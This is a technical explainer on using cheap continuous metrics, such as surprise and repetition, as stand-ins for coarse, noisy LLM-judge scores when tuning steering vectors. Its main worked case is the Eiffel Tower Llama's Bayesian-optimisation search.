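# Cheap continuous metrics as stand-ins for LLM-judge scores in steering and optimisation

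## What an LLM judge measures, and why its scores are hard to optimise

Researchers who alter a language model's behaviour need to check whether the change worked. Free text seldom comes with an answer key, so many of them prompt a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade each answer against a stated criterion. The grade, called a judge score, is usually a whole number on a short scale. Researchers use judge scores to compare models, choose settings and reward models during training. But each score requires at least one more model call, and the scores give a numerical search little guidance because they mostly stay the same and occasionally change for no reason. Researchers are therefore interested in cheap metrics, such as the probability of a text, its repetitiveness or the geometry of a model's activations, which need no judge and can replace the judge score or be used alongside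 it.

### Steering, log probability and correlation

Much of the evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it generates, in order to change its behaviour. At each layer a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the activation. A common recipe called difference-in-means takes some texts that show the target behaviour and some that do not, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector v. During generation the researcher adds it to the activation h:

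h ← h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. For example, suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If activations average (3, 1) on the positive texts and (1, 1) on the negative ones, then v = (2, 0), and α = 1.5 moves an activation of (0, 5) to (3, 5).

A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features. Many features have a meaning people can recognise. One might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and adding its direction to the activations makes the model more likely to mention the bridge.

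A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and several metrics that need little compute are calculated from the logarithm of that probability. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2 bits per token. When the probabilities come from the unsteered model, this average is the answer's surprise. Calculating it takes one pass through a model the researcher has already loaded. Surprise was one of the metrics used to guide the search in building the Eiffel Tower Llama, a model steered to talk about the Eiffel Tower.

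Researchers report how well a cheap metric tracks a judge, or how well one judge tracks another, as a correlation between −1 and 1. Three correlations are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same data. Suppose two judges grade the same four answers for coherence on a scale of 0 to 100. The first gives 10, 92, 94 and 96, and the second gives 10, 96, 94 and 92. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores lie along a straight line. Here it is 0.997, because both judges score one answer far below the rest, and that gap outweighs their disagreement about the other three. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, and it is only 0.2. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so τ is 0. Either judge can be used to filter out gibberish,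 but they rank the three good answers in opposite orders, so the choice of judge changes which answer comes out best.

### Three grades and a harmonic mean

Much of the steering literature takes as its reference the protocol in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts that uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge grades each steered answer in three separate calls. The concept score rates how well the answer incorporates the target concept, the instruct score how closely it relates to the user's instruction, and the fluency score how well formed the text is. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the judge must write a short explanation before giving it.

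Wu and colleagues separated the scores because, when they tried one prompt for everything, the judge usually failed to penalise a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Without a fluency score, a model could score highly with fragments that mention the right things but make no sense to a human reader. Wu and colleagues also describe the three-level scale as crucial for faithful and stable scores, so the coarseness that makes the scores hard to optimise comes at least partly from the need for stability.

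The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruct and fluency grades c, i and f:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

H counts as 0 whenever one of the three grades is 0, because as a grade approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and H approaches zero. The 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations of grades yield only five values of H.

| Grades, in any order | Harmonic mean | Combinations out of 27 |
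|---|---|---|
| at least one 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |

This is sensible for ranking finished methods, since an answer that fails on any criterion is a failure, but it is awkward for a search. When α is too small, the model writes a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept, so the grades are (0, 2, 2) and H is 0. When α is far too large, it writes incoherent text full of the concept, so the grades are (2, 0, 0) and H is again 0. H alone therefore doesn't indicate whether an optimiser should raise or lower α. It also misses partial progress, since going from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 2) raises two of the three grades to 2 but leaves H at 0.

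The published averages put a lower bound on how often answers score zero. The smallest non-zero value of H is 1, so a method's mean score cannot be lower than the share of its answers that score above zero. Wu and colleagues report a mean of 0.165 for steering with SAE features and 0.239 for difference-in-means, after choosing the best strength for each concept, so at least 83% of the SAE answers and 76% of the difference-in-means answers scored exactly zero. They chose the strength on five instructions per concept. If zeros occur independently at the SAE rate, all five answers at the best strength score zero about 41% of the time, which makes that strength indistinguishable from one that never works.

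Averaging the grades before combining them reduces the problem. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) still uses the three AxBench scores, on about 32,000 test examples, but its overall figures match, up to rounding, the harmonic mean of the three averaged grades. Two answers graded (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2) each have a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the grades first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. The second method gives an optimiser a smoother signal, but a setting can now score respectably even when none of its answers is good. Overall scores computed in these two ways are not comparable, even when the judge and its prompts are the same.

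### What a sweep costs

Nobody knows in advance at which layer to add a steering vector, or how strongly, so the usual procedure is to try a grid. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, sweep 22 layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for each behaviour, and their open-ended experiments have 32 validation prompts per behaviour. With AxBench's three judge calls per answer, a grid of that size comes to

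22 layers × 5 strengths × 32 prompts × 3 calls = 10,560 calls

for one behaviour in one model. Hundia and colleagues study five behaviours in three models, so judging the whole study this way would take 158,400 calls.

The 10,560 calls would cost only about $1.27 at GPT-4o mini's prices between December 2024 and January 2025, when Wu and colleagues ran their judge. The model then cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. This assumes 400 tokens in and 100 out per call, roughly what the AxBench prompts and a brief explanation require. A stronger judge at twenty times the price per token would bring the total to about $25. AxBench itself needed far more calls. With 500 concepts, 10 instructions and 14 strengths, one method at one layer takes 210,000 calls. Eight steering methods at four layers take 6.7 million, which would cost about $800 on the same assumptions.

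Other protocols cost more per setting. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, cite a figure of about $24 for evaluating one model on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions on which a judge compares a model's responses with a baseline's. At that price, evaluating each of the 110 settings as a separate model would cost about $2,640. Tuning the judge costs even more. They estimate that trying 4,480 judge configurations by the conventional method would cost around $2 million, compared with about $2,000 for their own procedure, which drops poor configurations early.

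When a small judge runs on the researcher's own hardware, generating answers can take much longer than judging them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a steering workflow named GRACE, used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as its judge. Generating 100 steered answers with the Gemma models under study took about four minutes, and judging them took about 30 seconds. At that rate, the 3,520 answers of the example sweep would take well over two hours to generate and about 18 minutes to judge. A metric that replaces the judge but still scores finished answers therefore saves only the smaller part of the time. To save the larger part, a metric must rule out settings before the model generates any answers. Robertson and colleagues still tried to limit judge calls. They dropped a third score, for relevance, because it moved with coherence and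 required an extra call without changing which settings ranked highest.

### A finer scale does not guarantee finer grades

The obvious way to improve a five-valued score is to let the judge use more numbers. Robertson and colleagues used a concept score and a coherence score, each from 0 to 100, and maximised the arithmetic mean of the two. Unlike a harmonic mean, this doesn't fall to zero when only one of the scores is zero, which already makes it better for a search. To check how far the result depended on the judge, they had GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite regrade the same 88,000 answers, from 800 combinations of concept and setting, and compared the judges' average scores for each combination.

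On coherence, Pearson's r was 0.97 for every pair of judges. Spearman's ρ was 0.76 and 0.74 for two of the pairs, but 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma. Robertson and colleagues attribute the gap to ties on a plateau between 90 and 100, where most reasonable text scores, and conclude that Pearson is the more useful summary. That is fair for their purpose, which is to show that the judges measure the same thing. As in the four-answer example, r is close to 1 because the judges agree about which settings wreck the text.

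Once an optimiser has left the region of broken text, however, almost every candidate sits on the plateau. Optimising further requires ranking those candidates, and the judges agree least on that ranking. The scale has 101 grades, but the judge seems to rely mostly on a few of them. Robertson and colleagues list, for each of 20 concepts, the lowest coherence grade that Gemma gave to any answer when they prompted for the concept instead of steering. Seven of the 20 minima are exactly 15 and four are exactly 25. Twenty numbers are weak evidence about the whole distribution, but a continuous measurement would not normally repeat exact values this often.

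The judges agree more closely on the concept score, with Spearman correlations between 0.88 and 0.96, but its level still depends heavily on the judge. For identical answers, the mean concept score was 59.2 under Gemma, 47.7 under GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 under Nova. When each judge picked the best of 39 steering settings by concept score times coherence, all three chose the same setting for 9 of the 20 concepts and three different settings for 4 concepts. The best setting therefore often depends on the judge, but the chosen settings had similar utilities, so the disagreement makes little difference to quality.

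The same judge model can give finer scores if we average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, instead of using the single grade it prints.

### Grading the same answer again

A score from a sweep is noisy for two reasons. The steered model's answers can vary in quality from prompt to prompt, and even on the same prompt if its output is random, so a mean over 5 or 32 answers is only an estimate. The judge adds noise if it samples its output, because it can then grade the same text differently on a second reading. Wu and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 1.0, which does not reduce the randomness of sampling.

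Several groups measured this second kind of noise in 2025 and 2026. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini (the AxBench judge) and the newer GPT-4.1 mini grade pairs of answers to 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, 50 times each. The judges also had to pick the better answer in each pair 50 times, and on average 13.6% of these verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The rate varied widely between questions. Under each judge, it was above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions and zero on another 8 to 10. The study is small, and Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes reversals more likely. But the late stage of an optimisation is similar, because all the remaining candidates are decent.

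The measurement closest to an actual search comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026). A judge scored eight successive attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables, then scored them all twice more. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of the 312 outputs, but the gap between the highest and lowest score reached 10 points for the worst 5% of outputs and 25 points at most. The set of top-scoring attempts was the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables, so a loop that keeps the top-scoring attempt would often have kept a different one in another round.

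Noise also varies with the criterion. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compares three runs of several judges on summaries and finds high self-agreement for coherence and consistency in the two stronger judges, but very low self-agreement for fluency in all of them. Fluency is one of the three AxBench grades, and the harmonic mean can amplify changes in it. When the other two grades are 2, a fluency grade that varies between 0 and 1 moves H between 0 and 1.5, three quarters of the whole range. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a single rubric item graded differently can also change the verdict, because a submission must pass every relevant item. The paper tests for this by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions four times each.

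Repetition reduces the noise, at a price. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from regrading, was 0.748 for a single grading and 0.937 for the average of five. That is what the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts for k independent gradings of reliability r:

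reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Raising the reliability from 0.748 to about 0.9 takes three gradings per answer, which increases the 10,560 calls to 31,680. To reach the same level, a noisier judge with an assumed reliability of 0.6 would need six gradings per answer, or 63,360 calls. Averaging over many answers also helps. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports ten runs of GPT-4o mini on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals of the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

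A cheaper way to reduce variation between a judge's repeated scores is to lower its sampling temperature. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance across repeats, depending on the judge, and that one judge became fully deterministic at temperature 0. Robertson and colleagues ran their Gemma judge at 0 for the main experiments. This makes a search repeatable, but it doesn't make the scores correct. The same audit found that judges were consistent but biased, each in its own direction, so repeating the grading only made a biased estimate more precise. Fixing the temperature also doesn't remove sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Yagubyan found that rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases he tested.

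### No gradient to follow

Even a free, noiseless judge with a fine scale would be hard to optimise against efficiently. The efficient way to optimise many numbers at once is to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change in each of them raises the objective fastest. Two steps between α and the judge score block this calculation. The steered model turns its probabilities into definite tokens, and the judge turns its own probabilities into a definite grade. If the model always picks the most probable token, a slight increase in α changes nothing until some token flips, and then the answer changes abruptly. The score is then a step function of α, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

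Robertson and colleagues therefore search without gradients. They use tree-structured Parzen estimation, which records which settings have scored well and which badly, then proposes new ones that resemble the good group more than the bad. They usually run 50 trials, each with 100 answers and two grades per answer. That takes 10,000 judgements to tune two unknowns, the layer and the strength, which is workable, but the same approach is not workable for a whole steering vector with thousands of entries.

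The AxBench methods that learn a vector by gradient descent train without the judge and use it afterwards to choose the steering strength. Two of them, the supervised steering vector and the benchmark's own new method, ReFT-r1, raise the log probability that the steered model assigns to example answers containing the concept. Another, the linear probe, learns a direction that separates tokens in texts with the concept from tokens in texts without it. Both the log probability and the probe's training error change gradually with every entry in the vector. Most of the optimisation in AxBench therefore already uses continuous quantities that take little compute, but this doesn't guarantee a good judge score. The supervised steering vector, which trains on log probability alone, finished last, with a mean of 0.026 out of 2.

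### What a substitute has to do

A useful stand-in metric takes little compute, is continuous, and correlates with the judge's scores. It can save compute by avoiding judge calls alone or by avoiding text generation as well, but avoiding judge calls alone saves little when the judge is a small local model. Continuous means that a small change in the setting produces a small but visible change in the metric, which matters most where the judge score is stuck at 0 or on its plateau. A metric computed from sampled text can take many values and still jump when one token changes, so a fine-grained metric does not necessarily have a gradient.

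Correlation needs the most care because it depends on which answers are included. A pooled correlation uses answers from all prompts and settings, while a within-group correlation uses only answers to one prompt or at one setting. A metric can have a high pooled correlation because it tracks which prompts are hard or which settings produce gibberish, and still be useless for choosing between two reasonable answers to the same prompt.

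How closely a cheap metric must correlate with the judge's scores depends on its use. A search target is used to choose the settings the model will run with, so it must rank the top candidates correctly. A rougher ranking is enough if the metric only narrows the field for the judge. A monitor only flags answers or training runs that go wrong. Nothing is being optimised to raise the metric, so it may only need to distinguish broken text from sound text. A training reward needs to be the most robust, because training changes the model's weights in whatever way raises the metric, including ways that were absent from the answers used to measure the correlation.

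## Surprise and repetition as search guides in the Eiffel Tower Llama

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered with an SAE feature so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the effect with the Eiffel Tower and an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. His search had to set the strengths of up to eight features at once, and the AxBench harmonic mean was too coarse and noisy to guide it alone. So he added metrics that don't require a judge, measured how they correlate with the judge's scores, and built two of them into the search objective.

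Informal trials had already shown that the range of useful steering strengths was narrow. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single strength suits both prompts. The concept may be partly responsible, since Robertson and colleagues later found that some concepts score well over a broad range of layers and strengths, while others score well only in a narrow range, where a small change lowers the score sharply.

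### Three metrics that need no judge

Louapre kept AxBench's three grades but used GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, as the judge. He also computed surprise, 3-gram repetition and whether the word "eiffel" appeared.

Surprise measures how improbable an answer is under the unsteered model. That model would rarely put the Eiffel Tower in a list of business ideas, so an answer that does should have high surprise. Louapre doesn't give the base of the logarithm used to compute surprise, but software of this kind normally uses the natural logarithm. If so, a surprise of 1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^(−1.2), or about 0.30.

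Surprise doesn't depend on what the answer is about. An answer obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge can have the same surprise as one obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, and so can an answer in broken grammar. It also has no natural zero. When a model samples at temperature 1.0, as it did in Louapre's first sweep, the expected surprise of an unsteered answer equals the entropy of the model's own output. That entropy is usually higher for a poem than for a factual question, so a poem may reach a given level of surprise with no steering at all. Louapre points out that surprise is one term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p (here the steered model) departs from another, q (the unsteered model):

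D(p‖q) = expected surprise − entropy of p

The full divergence would have been a cleaner metric because it is zero without steering, whatever the prompt. The steered model already computes the probabilities needed for it while generating.

Surprise can also miss looping, the most common way steering fails, because a language model tends to predict that a loop will continue once it has started. If a 256-token answer has 20 tokens with a surprise of 8 each, followed by a 236-token loop at 0.3 each, its average surprise is (160 + 70.8) / 256 = 0.90. That value is unremarkable, even though almost all of the answer is worthless.

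The repetition metric, which is the share of three-token sequences that have already occurred in the answer, covers this case. If each word is a token, "the tower is the tower is the tower" has six such sequences, and the last three repeat the first three, so the metric is 0.5. Louapre found that values above 0.2 tend to indicate harmful repetition in short answers. The metric doesn't detect gibberish that never repeats itself, and it doesn't measure whether the answer mentions the tower. It also tends to rise with length, because ordinary phrases recur in a long text, so a threshold or weight chosen on 256-token answers may be too strict for 512-token ones.

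The word check tests whether an answer contains "eiffel", in upper or lower case. It is the only one of the three metrics that concerns the concept itself, but it misses misspellings and indirect references, such as a large metal structure in Paris. It is also hard to apply to concepts without a distinctive name. It gives only a yes or no for each answer, so it isn't continuous. Louapre used it only for monitoring.

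### The sweep over one feature

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts published SAE features, listed only one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, number 21576. Louapre scaled its vector to length 1 and looked for a plausible range for the steering strength, α. Activations in this model typically have a length roughly equal to the layer number, so at layer 15 a strength of 15 would add a vector about as long as the activation itself. He swept α from 0 to about 15, with 50 prompts, temperature 1.0 and at most 256 tokens per answer.

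Below α = 5 the answers looked unsteered, with a concept score of zero, instruct and fluency scores close to 2, and little repetition. Between 5 and 10 the concept score, surprise and repetition rose, while instruct and fluency scores fell abruptly. Most of the change happened between 7 and 9, which is roughly half the typical activation length. Above 10 the concept score fell again and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E".

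The harmonic mean of the three scores peaked at about 0.45, at α = 8.5, where the average concept score was around 0.75, the instruct score 1.5 and the fluency score 1.0. Louapre rejected the arithmetic mean because it would have ranked unsteered answers higher. An unsteered answer typically scores 0 for concept and 2 for both instruct and fluency, which averages 1.33, while the scores at α = 8.5 average 1.08.

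He also describes the harmonic-mean curve as very noisy, and the noise can be estimated because each answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If the mean is 0.44, the standard deviation must lie between 0.50, when every successful answer scores 1, and 0.83, when every successful answer scores 2. With 50 answers per strength, the 95% confidence interval around the peak is between ±0.14 and ±0.23, wide enough that a neighbouring strength could easily be the true optimum. The chosen strength did hold up later, with a harmonic mean of 0.44 on a larger set of prompts.

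### Reading the correlation matrix

Louapre used the sweep to correlate all six metrics with each other.

| | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | "eiffel" | Surprise | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | −0.28 | −0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Instruct | −0.28 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.07 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Fluency | −0.37 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.67 | −0.90 |
| "eiffel" | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
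| Surprise | 0.57 | −0.45 | −0.67 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Repetition | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.09 | 0.53 | 1 |

Repetition has a correlation of −0.90 with both fluency and instruction following, which is remarkably strong for a metric that only counts repeated sequences. The correlation reflects how this model fails. Too much steering makes the model repeat itself, and the resulting answers are neither fluent nor responsive.

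Repetition and the concept score are related despite their zero correlation, because the concept score rises and then falls as α grows, while repetition keeps rising. Suppose that at five increasing strengths repetition is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the concept score is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The correlation is exactly 0 over all five strengths, but 1 over the first three. If Louapre had stopped the sweep at its best strength, he would probably have found a clear positive correlation, so the zero is partly a result of how far he increased α.

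The judge's instructions also help to separate the concept score from repetition. Louapre's concept prompt, closely modelled on AxBench's, tells the judge to disregard grammar and coherence, so a broken text can still earn a high grade if it is full of references to the tower. Hundia and colleagues report a similar case with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change. They asked a Gemma model whether it would accept a change to its conversational style. At α = 2, its answer scored +5 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to +5, and 2 out of 2 for fluency. At α = 10, it produced degenerate text that scored 0 for fluency, but the judge still gave it +3 for corrigibility. Hundia and colleagues filter on fluency because of such answers.

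Surprise correlates at +0.57 with the concept score and −0.67 with the fluency score. Maximising surprise would therefore produce gibberish, and minimising it would bring back the unsteered model, so Louapre gave it a target value instead.

Surprise tracks the concept score better than the word "eiffel" does (0.57 against 0.45), even though it contains no information about the Eiffel Tower. This is probably because steering strength affects both surprise and the concept score. Raising α makes answers less like those of the unsteered model and, up to a point, makes them mention the tower. Steering with a feature for something else would raise surprise in the same way, but an Eiffel Tower judge would give every answer a zero. The 0.57 therefore depends on having a vector that already points at the right concept.

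Taken together, the two continuous metrics carry more information about the concept than either does alone. Surprise rises when the answer mentions the tower and also when it falls apart, and repetition helps to separate the two. The published correlations are enough to work out how much this helps. If a linear regression predicts the concept score from surprise s and repetition r, and repetition is uncorrelated with the concept score, the share of variance it explains is

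R² = 0.57² / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.45

Surprise alone explains 0.57² = 0.32 of the variance in the concept score. Repetition has zero correlation with concept, but adding it improves the prediction because its negative coefficient discounts the surprise that comes from broken text. This was a good reason to use both metrics in one formula.

### A signal for answers that score zero

Louapre combined them in an auxiliary cost:

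cost = |surprise − 1.2| + 3 × repetition

He chose the target of 1.2 and the weight of 3 to maximise the correlation with the mean of the three judge scores. The cost plays no part when the judge gives a non-zero harmonic mean H. The full objective, which the search tries to maximise, is

objective = H if H > 0, and −0.05 × cost if H = 0

The following values of surprise and repetition are invented, but lie within the range of the sweep.

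| Answer | Surprise | Repetition | Cost | Grades (concept, instruct, fluency) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 | 0, 2, 2 | −0.035 |
| Well steered | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Degenerate | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.30 + 1.80 = 3.10 | 2, 0, 0 | −0.155 |

With the harmonic mean alone, the unsteered and degenerate answers would both score 0. The auxiliary penalty gives the search a direction, because slightly more steering from the unsteered answer moves surprise towards 1.2 and lowers the penalty, while less steering from the degenerate answer lowers both the surprise and repetition terms. If the judge had missed a subtle reference in the well-steered answer and given it a concept score of 0, its objective would have been −0.017, still better than the other two.

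The factor of 0.05 gives the continuous metrics much less weight than the judge's scores. A successful answer scores at least 1, which outweighs any plausible penalty. Even at α = 8.5, where more than half the answers score zero, a typical cost of about 1 lowers the average objective by only around 0.03. A poorly chosen cost could therefore have little effect on the final choice.

But the same factor makes the signal weak. In the example, the unsteered and degenerate answers differ by 0.12, and the unsteered answer differs from the overlooked well-steered one by less than 0.02. At a good setting, the harmonic mean has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 across answers. An optimiser that assumes constant noise may eventually learn to avoid the strengths that produce gibberish, but it will hardly detect the slope from the unsteered model to a good setting.

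### Searching with a Gaussian process

Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across the model. He kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23 because he thought the middle layers were most likely to represent abstract concepts. A grid search over eight strengths is impractical, since even five values per feature would give 5⁸ = 390,625 settings. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem with only four steering vectors applied at once. It calls choosing their strengths a complex optimisation problem and cites limited time and resources, including for judge scoring, as the reason for not tuning them exhaustively.

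Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which suits objectives that are expensive and noisy and have no gradient. It fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far, and uses this model to decide which setting to try next. His surrogate was a Gaussian process (GP), which predicts for every possible setting both an expected score μ and an uncertainty σ. It does so by assuming that nearby settings have similar scores. A function called the kernel states how similar, and Louapre used the common radial basis function:

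k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are two settings, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which scores stay similar. He refitted ℓ at every step.

The GP discounts a single high score and also uses it to update the expected scores at neighbouring settings. Suppose that before any data the expected score is 0 at every setting with a variance of 1, that each evaluation has a noise variance of 1, and that the first evaluation returns 1.5. Because the noise variance equals the prior variance, the GP attributes half of the observed score to noise, so the expected score at that setting becomes 1.5 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.75 and the variance falls to 0.5. One length scale away, where the kernel is e^(−1/2) = 0.61, the expected score is 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the variance is still 0.82. If a second evaluation at the original setting returns 0, the expected score there drops to (1.5 +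 0)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

An acquisition function then turns these predictions into a choice. Expected improvement measures how much a candidate is likely to beat the best score so far, counting failures as zero. Suppose that the best score is 0.5, that candidate A has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and that candidate B has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.6. The expected improvement is 0.04 for A and 0.19 for B, so the search tries B, which looks slightly worse on average but might be much better. With noisy scores nobody knows the best score so far, and the highest observation may be a fluke. Louapre therefore used noisy expected improvement, which compares the candidate with the best of the true scores f at the tested settings x₁, x₂ and so on:

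NEI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − max f(xᵢ))]

The GP supplies the average E over all the values that these true scores could plausibly have.

Each evaluation used one prompt and one sampled answer. Louapre argues that averaging over several prompts would waste effort on unpromising settings, and that the GP can do the averaging. Every five steps he re-evaluated the setting with the best predicted score, so that one lucky answer couldn't keep a setting ranked first for long. Because activation vectors get longer in later layers, he also divided each strength by its layer number, and he searched between 0 and 1 on this scale. The best strength from the single-feature sweep corresponds to 8.5 / 15 = 0.57.

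Louapre chose the final setting without further model calls. The GP's predictions are smooth functions of the strengths, so they have the gradient that the judge score lacks. He ran gradient-based searches from 500 random starting points for settings with a high predicted score and low uncertainty, then grouped the end points that had converged to the same optimum and took the best group.

*Steer2Adapt* (2026) uses a similar method to combine steering vectors, with 400 evaluations per run. Its GP has a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which allows for a rougher objective than the radial basis function does. That kernel may be safer when behaviour changes as abruptly as it did between α = 7 and 9 in Louapre's sweep. Louapre doesn't report his total number of evaluations. If a run took 400, with three judge calls each, it would need 1,200 calls, compared with the 10,000 judgements that Robertson and colleagues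 used to tune one layer and one strength. Most of that reduction comes from scoring one answer per evaluation instead of 100, and none comes from the continuous metrics.

### Results on 400 prompts

For the final comparison, Louapre used 400 prompts and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. The baseline was the unsteered model with a system prompt instruction to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. Prompting reached a harmonic mean of 1.67, while basic steering, with one feature at α = 8.5, reached only 0.44. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency, compared with a fluency of 1.55 for the prompted model. Their average repetition was 0.27, above the level Louapre associates with damaged answers.

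Anyone who computes the harmonic mean of those three averages gets a very different number:

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) = 1.00

Averaging the grades before combining them, as MetaSteer appears to do, gives 1.00. AxBench combines the grades for each answer and then averages the results, as Jørgensen and Hansen explain in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal of the benchmark's negative results for SAEs. Louapre's 0.44 is consistent with AxBench's order. The invented mix of answers below comes close to all of his averages.

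| Share of answers | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 24% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 17% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 0.435 |

In this mix, under a third of the answers are any good. The rest either ignore the tower or mention it in broken text. Other mixes would also give a mean of 0.44, but in all of them at least 56% of the answers score zero.

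Louapre then tried to improve on basic steering, partly by clamping, which sets the activation's component along the steering vector to a fixed value instead of adding to the existing value. If v = (1, 0) and α = 8.5, adding moves an activation of (3, 5) to (11.5, 5), while clamping moves it to (8.5, 5). Clamping raised the concept score without harming the other scores. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than addition in their Gemma models. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp, in a Gemma model, and bring the performance of SAE steering close to that of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but not to that of prompting. They also chose features by a new method, so their result doesn't settle whether clamping helps.

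The Bayesian optimisation achieved little by comparison. Louapre optimised two features, in layers 15 and 19, and then all eight. In both cases fluency and instruction following improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the harmonic mean was only marginally better than with one feature. With 400 answers per group, a difference between two groups is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 × 2/√800 = 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.07 to 0.12 in harmonic mean for scores that vary as much as those of basic steering.

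The Eiffel Tower Llama gives a rough idea of the total progress in its list of open questions, where it reports that about 20% of prompts receive a zero on at least one score. This cannot refer to basic steering, where the share is at least 56%. If it describes the best steered version, then about 80% of that version's answers get at least 1 on every score, and its harmonic mean is at least about 0.8. Steering would then have improved by more than 80% over the basic version but still be behind prompting. Nearly all of the gain would have come from clamping and the generation settings rather than the search.

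Louapre suggests two explanations for the disappointing search. The features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts, or the search may have missed the true optimum because the objective was noisy.

### What the auxiliary cost contributed

Louapre's objective applies the auxiliary cost only when the harmonic mean is zero, and checking that requires the judge's grades. Every evaluation therefore still needs the judge, and the cheap metrics save nothing, although Louapre concludes that they can guide optimisation without constant recourse to costly judge evaluations. They do make the objective less coarse, since all the answers that would have tied at 0 now have different scores.

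Repetition takes almost no time to compute, so the search could make fewer judge calls by checking it first and sending the judge only answers whose repetition is below a set limit. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses repetition similarly. For each of seven models, it chooses the layer and range of strengths that maximise the range of behaviour steering can produce, subject to one limit on repetition and another on unparseable answers. Used as a limit, repetition excludes bad settings, but lowering it further does not improve the score of a setting that already qualifies.

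The constants in the cost are harder to defend. Louapre fitted them to the mean of the three judge scores, apparently the same arithmetic mean that he had rejected because it favours the unsteered model. His matrix shows how little that mean has to do with the concept. If the three judge scores varied equally, the correlation between repetition and their mean would be

(0 − 0.90 − 0.90) / √(3 + 2 × (0.80 − 0.28 − 0.37)) = −0.99

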